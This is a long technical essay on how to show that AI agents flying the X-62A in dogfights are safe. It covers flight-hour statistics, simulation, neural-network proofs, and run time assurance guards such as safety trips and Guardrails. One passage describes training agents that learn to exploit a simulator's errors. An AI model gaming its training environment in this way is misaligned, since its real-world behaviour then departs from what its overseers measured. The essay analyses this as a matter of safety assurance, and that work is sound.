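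Cubic gives no figures for the delay or the accuracy of the data. In *Evaluation of a Wireless Network to Support Live, Virtual, and Constructive (LVC) Training*, Veytser, McGarry and colleagues (2016) used a computer emulation to test a data link designed for training pods of this kind. Each message took 20 or 40 milliseconds to send. The link lost about 0.5% of its data packets with no competing traffic and 34.5% with the heaviest traffic. Simulated fights turned out much as they did on a perfect network until losses reached about 15%.

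That is reassuring for training, but the researchers judged the fights by who shot down whom, when, and with how many shots. A position error of 100 feet might not change any of those results, but it matters a great deal when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart.

To see how delay and error reduce the separation, suppose a jet flown by a human and one flown by an AI are due to pass with 1,000 feet between their tracks. Three seconds before the pass, the human turns towards the AI's track at 5 g, which moves the human's jet about 725 feet sideways by the time they pass. If the AI turns away at 5 g at the same instant, its jet moves just as far and the gap stays at 1,000 feet.

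In practice the AI starts late. Allow 0.04 seconds for the message, 0.06 for measurement and computing, and 0.5 for the roll. The AI then has 2.4 seconds left and moves only 464 feet. Suppose the link also drops out for 0.4 seconds at the worst moment, and each aircraft is 50 feet closer to the other's track than the data show. The effects add up as follows:

| Condition | Distance at the pass |
|---|---|
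| AI turns away at once | 1,000 feet |
| AI turns 0.6 seconds late | 739 feet |
| The link also drops out for 0.4 seconds | 598 feet |
| Each position is also wrong by 50 feet | 498 feet |

Each failure here is small, but together they put the jets just inside the 500-foot bubble. The time taken to roll uses up more of the separation than anything else, and better data wouldn't shorten it. The assumed position errors are deliberately high, because pods that use the same satellites will share some of their errors, and shared errors cancel out.

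If the pods send ten position messages a second and lose each one independently, a dropout of four in a row happens about 1.4% of the time at the heaviest load that Veytser and colleagues tried, and less than one time in a billion at the lightest. Two jets alone on a test range are probably much nearer the lightest load. But the emulation didn't account for the aircraft's own body blocking the signal, which could make a steeply banked jet lose several messages in a row.

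The human pilot's behaviour matters more than any of this. If the human had held a steady course, an AI that reacted late would still have passed 1,000 feet away, or 900 feet away allowing for the position errors. A test team can brief its own pilot on when to turn and which side to pass on, but it can't brief an enemy or a stranger who enters the area.

It also can't count on an unfamiliar aircraft to carry a pod. In TWZ's *New Radar Sought To Help X-62A Test Jet Take Next Leap*, Valpiani said the team planned to add sensing to the X-62A, and the complexity that comes with it. The 27 intercepts in April 2026 were a step toward this. Lockheed Martin reports that the AI found its target, a T-38 training jet, with an infrared sensor in a pod under the X-62A.

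A passive sensor measures direction directly but has to infer distance, because it sends out no pulse to time. A one-degree error in direction misplaces the target by 157 feet at a distance of 9,000 feet, but by only 17 feet at 1,000. Direction errors therefore matter less as the aircraft get closer, but a wrong estimate of distance can make the AI's estimate of the time left twice the true figure. Radar measures distance directly, and Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an upgrade will add one to the X-62A. DARPA (2026) reports that the team has automated the sensors as well as the flight controls on the modified F-16s in Florida.

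Neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler says how close the X-62A came to the T-38. An intercept can succeed from miles away, so the 27 successes don't show that an agent relying on its own sensors could keep 500 feet from an aircraft that was trying to outmanoeuvre it.

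## What flight hours, simulation and proof show about the AI

An agent that fails one intercept in ten still has about a 6% chance of completing 27 in a row, so ruling out rare errors takes far more evidence than such a record. To get it, engineers can fly the agent for longer, run it through simulated fights, or prove mathematically what its network will do.

### Counting clean flight hours

Suppose an agent makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and an error in one hour makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it flies n hours without one is

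chance of a clean record = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, choose a confidence level C, such as 95%, and look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 1 − C chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the highest plausible error rate per hour is 3 divided by the number of error-free hours. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of flying that long without an error. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

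AI flew the X-62A for about 17 hours in December 2022. If it made no dangerous errors in that time, its error rate was below about 0.18 per hour, or one every five hours and 40 minutes. The F-16 has had roughly three Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its lifetime in US Air Force service. (A Class A mishap kills or permanently disables someone, destroys the aircraft or does millions of dollars of damage.) Showing that an AI makes dangerous errors no more often than that would take about 100,000 flight hours without one, nearly 6,000 times as many as the X-62A flew under AI control that month. Showing a rate of no more than one in a billion per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures on airliners, would take 3 billion error-free hours.

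The comparison with the F-16 is rough. The F-16's mishap rate covers all flying, including routine transits, and dogfighting is probably more dangerous than the average flight hour. But the rate also includes engine failures and bird strikes, which an AI-flown jet would suffer too, so to match that rate, the agent's own errors could account for only part of it.

Because the safety pilot is there to prevent crashes, the error count should include every error that would have led to a crash without intervention. A single such error in the 17 hours would raise the bound from 0.18 to 0.28 per hour. The logs should also record how the software failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log records only that software failed, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.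 For the X-62A, a disconnection for pulling too many g and one on a collision course should be recorded as different events.

Flight hours are not really independent, because test teams repeat similar set-ups. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), once an assessor allows for this, more failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence in the software. This is because a very long run without failures is also what you'd expect if the software kept getting much the same easy test.

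### The billion-hour problem

The difficulty is much older than AI pilots. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

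A target of one failure in a billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

Measuring how fast the software is improving and extending the trend does not remove the need for very long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six were removed. On that trend, the program would reach the target failure rate after the removal of 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on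 some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An agent that gets visibly better every week may therefore be losing its common errors while keeping the rare ones, and a single rare error in a dogfight may be enough to cause an accident.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for t hours. Their answer for the chance that it runs for another s hours is

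t / (t + s)

After 17 flight hours without a dangerous error, the chance of another 17 without one is only 50%, and the chance of completing one more 85-minute flight without one is about 92%. No test team would accept an 8% chance of a dangerous error on the next flight if those hours were its only evidence.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Test teams also have other evidence, including simulation results, design reviews and knowledge of the safeguards. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a test record. Before the test, the assessor states how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities according to how likely the test results would be at each rate. The danger is that an optimistic starting belief can determine the conclusion before testing begins.

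Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce that danger by asking the assessor for very little. The assessor gives only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every set of detailed beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the most pessimistic. If p is the rate that the tests have to rule out, the number of clean hours comes to very nearly

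n = ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. By the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Caution about the starting belief can therefore require more miles than the classical method.

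The same formula works for the F-16. Let p be 3 in 100,000 hours and the goal be 100 times better. With 90% starting confidence, the requirement falls from 100,000 hours to about 25,000. But the X-62A's 17 hours would raise the assessor's confidence that the agent meets p by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the final confidence would be what the assessor started with.

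Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable for a car or an aircraft as a whole, but the 90% is then mostly a belief about the safeguards, and we learn little from it about the agent. High starting figures in general also call for caution. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare "are so often wrong".

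### What retraining does to the count

At least five agents shared the 17 hours. If five had split the time equally, each would have flown for 3.4 hours, enough to show only that its rate of dangerous errors was below 0.88 per hour. If each of the 12 flights had carried a newly retrained version, the upper bound for each version would have been about 2.1 per hour, or one every 28 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues don't make the assessor start again from zero after each update. The assessor can carry over part of the record by stating a confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old agent has flown the 25,000 clean hours from the F-16 example. Applying their formula gives these requirements for its successor:

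| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 7,000 |
| 80% | about 64,000 |

The last row is correct, even though an assessor who ignored the old agent and assessed the new one from scratch would need only 25,000 hours. That assessor would have to be 90% confident that the new agent itself meets the ambitious goal, and someone who is only 80% sure that retraining did no harm can't honestly claim that. The table therefore shows how doubt about retraining increases the hours required. Even a 1% doubt requires 400 times as many hours as AI flew in December 2022.

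Littlewood and Strigini also quantify how much a training process's past successes support confidence in its next agent. If the process has succeeded n times out of n, then without prior knowledge the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so after 20 good agents there is still a 4.5% chance that the 21st is bad. This assumes that the first 20 are known to be good, and showing that would itself have taken a huge number of flight hours.

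More recent work gives old evidence similarly modest value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. They kept the software fixed and left updates to future work, so old evidence could well count for less after an agent is retrained.

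### A million fights before breakfast

Simulation seems to solve the shortage of flight hours. Shield AI's agents trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day. If each fight lasts three minutes, a million fights a day would supply the 100,000 hours needed to match the F-16's mishap rate in two days. The training fights don't count because the agent was still changing, but the same computers could run the finished agent just as fast.

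In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator, and the check that decides between pass and fail, can be trusted.

More simulated fights don't reduce the doubt about whether the simulator matches real flight. Suppose one real fight in 100 contains something the simulator gets wrong, such as the turbulence behind the other jet, and the agent makes a dangerous error in one in 100 of those fights. The agent will then make such an error about once in 10,000 real fights, and a billion simulated fights without an error would not reveal it.

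Every simulator leaves something out. Search's open-source training program represents the F-16's motion with 13 equations, covering forces, rotation, position and engine lag. According to Search, models of this type may treat the Earth as flat or the airframe as rigid. These simplifications are sensible because they make the simulation fast and probably matter little in a three-minute fight, but small errors in timing or drag may matter more.

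Training can also teach an agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated jet turns slightly tighter at low speed than the real one, agents that slow down will win more fights, and training will favour them. The agent then spends much of its time in the conditions where the simulator is wrong. A human pilot who knows the real jet would notice the difference, but the agent has nothing to compare the simulated jet with.

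The December 2022 flights were the first test of these agents on a real fighter. DARPA had planned an intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, but reports that the X-62A let the programme skip it and save a year or more. Hefron didn't say what differences from simulation the team had found. The opponents were still simulated, so the differences probably came from the X-62A, its data or its timing, not from the other jet's behaviour.

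*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical formation-flying test in which the lead aircraft could be a computer model, a ground simulator flown by a person, or a real jet. The AI-flown aircraft receives the same kind of signal in each case, so engineers can change one thing at a time. If the AI misbehaves while following a computer model, there is no crewed lead aircraft for it to hit, and engineers know that another pilot didn't cause the problem.

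To correct a simulator, engineers feed it the commands recorded in flight and compare the simulated path with the real one. Suppose the real jet starts its 5 g turn a tenth of a second later than the simulated one. After three seconds it has moved 677 feet sideways instead of 725. Adding the delay to the simulator removes the 48-foot error, at least for that manoeuvre.

However, different combinations of wrong simulator settings can produce the same flight path. A simulator with too little drag and too little thrust may match a steady turn perfectly but become inaccurate when the pilot closes the throttle. Engineers can guard against this by checking the simulator against flights they didn't use to adjust it. Where uncertainty remains, they can test the agent across a range of delays and drag values and require it to cope with all of them. A better simulator, unlike an agent's clean record,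 remains useful after the agent is retrained, so it may be the most useful thing that a small number of flights can provide.

### Looking for trouble on purpose

Random simulated fights are an inefficient way to find rare errors. Suppose one fight in 10,000 includes a late, steep crossing, and the agent makes a dangerous error in 1% of these. Random testing would need about a million fights to produce one error. If engineers simulate only fights with late, steep crossings, 1,000 fights will produce about ten errors. Multiplying the 1% error rate by the one-in-10,000 frequency then gives the overall rate, one in a million.

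This method, importance sampling, requires someone to know which conditions are likely to cause failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search program that finds those conditions automatically. The program controls the disturbances in the simulation and receives a reward for causing a near collision and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it gradually learns the most probable ways for the system to fail.

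A failure found like this is solid evidence, provided it can also happen in the real aircraft. Engineers can replay it, understand it and retrain the agent. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the search may have been poor. Estimates of the overall failure rate also depend on the assumed frequency of steep crossings, and nobody has a large enough record of AI dogfights to measure that frequency.

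### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including all those that nobody thought to test. Take a tiny network that receives one measurement, d, between 0 and 2, and decides how many g to pull:

h₁ = max(0, d)
h₂ = max(0, d − 1)
g = 4 + 2h₁ − 3h₂

Each h is a common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network must never command more than 7 g.

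A quick way to bound the command is to take the worst value of each neuron separately. Since h₁ can be as high as 2 and h₂ as low as 0, the command can't exceed 4 + 4 − 0 = 8 g. This bound is correct but not tight enough, because it combines values that can't occur together. When h₁ is 2, d must be 2, so h₂ is 1 rather than 0.

Splitting the problem at d = 1, where the second neuron switches on, solves this. For d from 0 to 1, h₂ is 0 and the command is 4 + 2d. For d from 1 to 2, both neurons are on and the command is 7 − d. Each formula is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end of its range, and it's enough to check d = 0, 1 and 2. The commands there are 4, 6 and 5 g. This proves that the network never commands more than 6 g for any d from 0 to 2.

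The cases multiply with each added neuron, because each neuron can be on or off. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak and a strong turn to each side.

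Each network has 300 neurons of this type, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to avoid checking them all. Their program searches for an input that breaks the requirement. It first ignores the on-off rule, which leaves an easy problem in linear algebra, and then repairs the neurons that violate the rule one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when the repairs keep failing. The search ends with either an input that breaks the requirement, which engineers can study, or a proof that no such input exists.

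Katz and colleagues checked 42 networks against the requirement that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They proved that all 42 met it. When they checked another requirement, they found an encounter in which a network gave advice it shouldn't have, an error that random testing could easily have missed.

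The proof is impressive, but at those speeds the aircraft would close the distance in less than a second, so a network can satisfy the requirement and still warn far too late. Engineers would have to prove further requirements about what the network advises several seconds earlier, and then show that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision.

### From one command to a whole fight

Proof gets hard at that last step. The ACAS Xu result concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but a collision in a dogfight results from hundreds of commands, the jet's response to each, and what the opponent does.

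In principle, a program can start with every position and speed the aircraft might have, calculate every command the network might give, and work out every state the aircraft could then reach, repeating this for each step. To keep the calculation manageable, it has to round the set of possible states outwards, and the excess compounds. If each step makes the set just 1% too wide, then at 50 steps a second it is more than four times too wide after three seconds and about 145 times too wide after ten. The set may then include collisions that could never happen, so the proof fails even if the agent is safe.

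Better mathematics can't remove the uncertainty about what the opponent will do. A jet pulling 5 g can end up anywhere within about 725 feet of its expected position after three seconds. If a proof has to allow for all of those positions, no agent could pass from some starting positions. The proof therefore has to assume something about the other pilot, for example that they follow the training rules, and it doesn't apply to a fight in which they break them.

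ACAS Xu also had the advantage of a table of correct answers. Nobody has a table of the right command for every moment of a dogfight, so engineers can prove only the requirements they manage to write down. The agent that came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials had 12,288 neurons in the hidden layer of each of its networks, compared with 300 for ACAS Xu. A proof for an agent with a memory must also cover every possible history. Even a complete proof applies only to a mathematical description of the aircraft, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, so a wrong drag value undermines it just as it undermines a simulation.

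Retraining undermines proof less than it undermines evidence from flight hours. A proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one, but a computer can rerun the check overnight, while nobody can refly 25,000 hours after every change. Proof is therefore well suited to an agent that changes every week, as long as the requirements are small and well chosen, such as never commanding more than a set number of g.

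Recent work on the F-16 often provides evidence weaker than proof. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained an agent in simulation to hold a set airspeed using the throttle. They wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. In the basic version, the speed had to stay within 5% of the target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run.

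A second program, the shield, checked each throttle command before it took effect. It predicted the airspeed over the next six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and added a margin for error. The researchers set this margin using conformal prediction, comparing earlier predictions with the actual airspeeds and choosing a margin wide enough to contain 70% of the errors. The shield then looked for a throttle setting that met the requirement even at the worst speed within the margin.

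The agent was tested alone, with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move, and with the full shield, 20 times each in each of four settings. In the easiest two settings, every run met the requirement. The hardest setting added a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed, and tightened the requirement to 2% over the last five seconds. In that setting, the agent succeeded in 60% of runs alone, 75% with the simple limit and 95% with the full shield.

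The gain over the unshielded agent is probably real. The two protected versions differ by only four runs out of 20, which could easily be luck. The shield also scored 100% in the second-hardest setting, but 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per run. Because the shield is cautious, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3 to settle after an ordinary change of target speed.

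Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee, which seems too generous. A 70% margin allows nearly a third of the single-step predictions to fall outside it, and they measured the errors in calm conditions, so even 70% may not hold in harder ones. The simulation also kept the aircraft straight and level and tracked only its airspeed and engine power, a much simpler task than avoiding another jet.

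## Run time assurance: software that limits the AI

It's much easier to prove something about a pull-up than about a dogfight. A pull-up has one aim, a few steps and no opponent, so engineers can calculate how much height it needs and test the answer many times. Run time assurance, the idea behind Rushby's guardrail, uses this difference by having a simple system take over from the complex one, or change its commands, while the simple system can still keep the aircraft safe.

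### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines two controllers to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). The high-assurance controller does a modest job and engineers can check it completely, while the high-performance controller can be as complicated as its designers like. Slides on the paper give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new primary controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's.

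A third component decides which controller flies. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the aircraft followed the complex controller's command for one more step. It doesn't have to work out whether the command is a good one, which might be impossible. If recovery would still be possible, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover the aircraft. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller commands.

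In their analysis of a hypothetical formation-flying test, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three types of guard by how they intervene. Switching guards replace the AI's commands with a planned manoeuvre and then return control. Latched guards keep control for longer, until the aircraft meets set criteria. Filtering guards make small changes to the AI's commands.

If an AI dives towards a minimum height of 10,000 feet, a switching guard pulls the jet up and returns control to the AI, which may immediately dive again. A latched guard might keep control until the jet is level at 12,000 feet. A filter gradually slows the descent so that the jet levels out just above the limit. The filter interrupts the AI least, which is useful in a dogfight, but it's probably the hardest to verify because its output always depends on the AI's command.

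### Automatic collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that guards work comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. It compares an F-16's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It waits until the last moment so that pilots can fly low intentionally, and they can override it.

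How late the system can intervene depends on how much height the recovery uses. A jet descending at 400 feet per second that needs one second to roll level loses 400 feet during the roll. It then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels 1 g, so the descent slows at 4 g, or 129 feet per second squared, and the jet loses another 400² / (2 × 129) = 620 feet. The system can therefore wait until the jet is about 1,020 feet above the ground, plus a buffer for errors, before overriding the pilot.

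*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began its recovery at about the time of the third call, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

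Air Combat Command reports that the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If the pull-ups are treated as independent trials, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

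The Arizona rescue also shows that a guard can work without a competent pilot. The guard must still suit the aircraft it's on, however. After Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, its military pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation of Auto GCAS. The two sides have been testing new flight-control software for the system since July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

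Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the other aircraft moves and no map shows where it is. In the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), each aircraft broadcasts its position and path over a data link. Onboard computers detect conflicts and coordinate the escape so that the two jets don't dodge in the same direction. Lockheed Martin (2003) reported testing the data link and algorithms against a ground station using VISTA, the jet that later became the X-62A.

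In 2017 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) successfully flight-tested a combined ground and air collision avoidance system. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, but the system didn't enter service because no suitable operational data link existed, according to AFRL. The link was still a difficulty in July 2025. AFRL's Kevin Price said that both aircraft must have it and that it must update their positions at least 20 times a second, ideally 40, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). At 20 updates a second, two jets approaching head-on at a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second get 88 feet closer between updates.

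Price also said that fighters can manoeuvre aggressively within 500 feet of each other without the system intervening "unless the aircraft are going to hit". That would make it well suited to AI dogfights, but the accounts of the X-62A's dogfights don't mention the system. Hobbs and colleagues write that in Have Raider, an earlier project on the same jet, Auto ACAS only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

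### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A certainly had one guard, a system of safety trips that is much older than the AI. The trips monitor more than 200 limits, and the Air Force proved the design in the late 1990s, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The 2022 upgrade did not change the core trip system.

A trip disconnects the experimental controller, then stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues class this as a switching guard, although it resembles a latched one because control passes to a person and doesn't return to the AI automatically.

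A trip has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit it protects, because disconnecting the agent and stopping the rise in load both take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airframe can take 9 g and an agent can make the load rise by 8 g per second. If the disconnection takes 0.1 seconds and the load keeps rising for another 0.15 seconds, it rises by 2 g after the trip begins, so engineers have to set the trip at 7 g or lower. For the same reason, experiments on the X-62A are limited to part of the F-16's normal range of flight, which leaves the rest as room for recovery.

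William Gray, the chief test pilot, was a safety pilot in the programme and found the trips "disconcerting". Gray told The Air Current that after a trip, things still appear to be getting worse at first, "but then they slowly get better". Gray still thought the trips protected the aircraft very well from "completely unproven robots". The team rated all of these flight tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

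That rating is easy to accept for an AI flying alone, but whether it is reasonable near another jet depends on what the 200 limits cover. The Air Current says they keep the aircraft within a safe operating envelope, which usually means limits on measures such as speed, load and angle to the airflow. It doesn't mention a limit on the distance to another aircraft. An agent could fly straight at another jet without exceeding any limit on its own speed or load.

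In April 2026, a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested a different kind of limit on the X-62A. Kohler describes "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users. These limits could change from one mission to the next, whereas the safety trips protect the same airframe every time. The team also installed a third party's autonomous agent. Kohler doesn't list the limits or say whether an agent tried to break them, so the announcement shows that the rules were used in flight, but not how well they work.

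### Safe sets and barriers

To keep an AI within a limit, software must check whether the AI can still avoid breaking it, not only whether it has already done so. Suppose a jet flying at 550 mph is 2,000 feet from a geofence, an invisible boundary that it must not cross, and is heading straight towards it. The jet hasn't broken the limit yet, but a level 4 g turn at that speed has a radius of about 5,200 feet, so it would cross the fence even if it started such a turn immediately.

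The allowed set contains every state in which the aircraft is within its limits now. A state includes speed and direction as well as position. The safe set is smaller, and contains only states from which the aircraft can stay within its limits from then on. It must be control invariant, which means that from every state in the set, some command the aircraft can carry out will keep the aircraft in the set. The jet 2,000 feet from the fence is in the allowed set but not in the safe set.

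To use this in flight, engineers define a number h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. The guard then has to keep h from falling below zero. It can do this by enforcing the barrier condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the aircraft is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If h is simply the height above a minimum and α is 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 500 feet it may descend at 50 feet per second, and at 100 feet at only 10. It can get as close as it likes to the minimum but never goes through it.

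A filter applies this condition to the AI's commands. Every time the AI sends one, the filter looks for the command u that

makes |u − u_AI|² as small as possible, while satisfying the barrier condition

If the AI's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. Suppose the condition at some moment is 2n + p ≥ 8, where n is the load in g and p is the roll rate in tens of degrees per second. The AI commands 2 g and 10 degrees per second, which gives 5. The filter changes this to 3.2 g and 16 degrees per second, which gives exactly 8. Raising the load alone would have taken 3.5 g, which is further from the original command. Which command is nearest depends on how the engineers weigh g against degrees per second.

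Molnar and colleagues derived filters of this type for collision avoidance and geofences. A short formula gives the filter's output, so even a modest computer can calculate it many times a second. In one simulation, another aircraft approached from the side at 400 feet per second, starting 10,000 feet away, and would have collided with the controlled aircraft in 25 seconds. The filter made the controlled aircraft speed up and climb out of the way, then let it return to its course.

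The same filter failed at a geofence. Its formula accounted for speed and pitch but not roll, so it couldn't make the aircraft turn. Instead, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the fence. This satisfied the formula because a stationary aircraft doesn't cross a fence, but a real aircraft would have fallen. Molnar and colleagues then added roll to the formula, and the new filter avoided both the other aircraft and the fence. The first version shows that a filter proven correct for a simplified aircraft can give an absurd command to a real one.

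The researchers also assume in their proofs that the aircraft can carry out any command the filters give. They tuned the filters so that the commands stayed reasonable in simulation, but they deferred a proof that includes the aircraft's limits.

### Blending in a backup manoeuvre

One way to include those limits is to choose a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can certainly fly. The guard repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this manoeuvre immediately. The current state is safe if the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a condition that the aircraft can maintain, such as level flight away from the fence. Engineers don't have to map the whole safe set in advance, because the guard checks the current state during flight.

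Singletary and colleagues use this method in Guardrails, the software that they tested on the X-62A. The margin h is the smallest distance to any limit along the predicted backup path, with a further check that the path ends safely. Guardrails then blends the desired command with the backup command:

k = (1 − λ) × k_desired + λ × k_backup

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

When h is large, λ is nearly 0 and the pilot or AI has control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre. The constant β sets how close to the edge this change happens.

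Take β = 0.01 per foot, and suppose that the AI asks for 0.5 g, which steepens a dive, while the backup is a 5 g pull-up:

| Margin h | λ | Command to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.007 | 0.53 g |
| 200 feet | 0.14 | 1.1 g |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 2.2 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 5 g |

The margin in the table is the aircraft's height above the limit minus the height it would lose while recovering. The diving jet in the Auto GCAS example needed 1,020 feet to recover, so at 1,120 feet above its minimum height its margin is 100 feet, and the backup already has more than a third of the control. A jet in level flight at the same height has a margin of 1,120 feet, so λ is practically zero and its pilot would notice nothing.

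This is also why the blend is safe even though it mixes in a bad command, provided the prediction is right. The AI can reduce the margin to zero but no further, because at zero it has no control left. The backup manoeuvre still works from that point, since that is how the guard calculated the margin.

### Guardrails in flight

The X-62A flew Guardrails five times between 9 and 20 September 2024. In 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on load, height and position, separately and in combination. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from the fence. For load, Guardrails used a simpler method, blocking any command outside the limits.

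The load limits were 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails held the command at 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had modelled the jet's response as a smooth approach to the commanded value, but the real jet overshot it.

The aircraft stayed between the height limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet throughout. While the pilot kept pushing towards a limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and Guardrails. The researchers could have reduced this by giving Guardrails more control near the limit, but chose to leave the pilot some. At the geofence, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence. One combined test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits.

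Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, which is fair for height and position but slightly generous for load, given the overshoots. At 95% confidence, 14 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% per test point. The mathematics makes a low failure rate more likely, but only to the extent that the underlying model fits the jet.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in all these flights, although its designers also intend it for AI. A test pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good substitute for a badly behaved agent in some ways. But an agent can send 50 commands a second and might alternate between extremes faster than anyone can move a stick, so tests with a person don't show how smoothly Guardrails would handle that. The flights also didn't test avoiding another aircraft. The researchers suggest adding this by using an evasive manoeuvre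 as the backup and including the distance between the aircraft in the margin.

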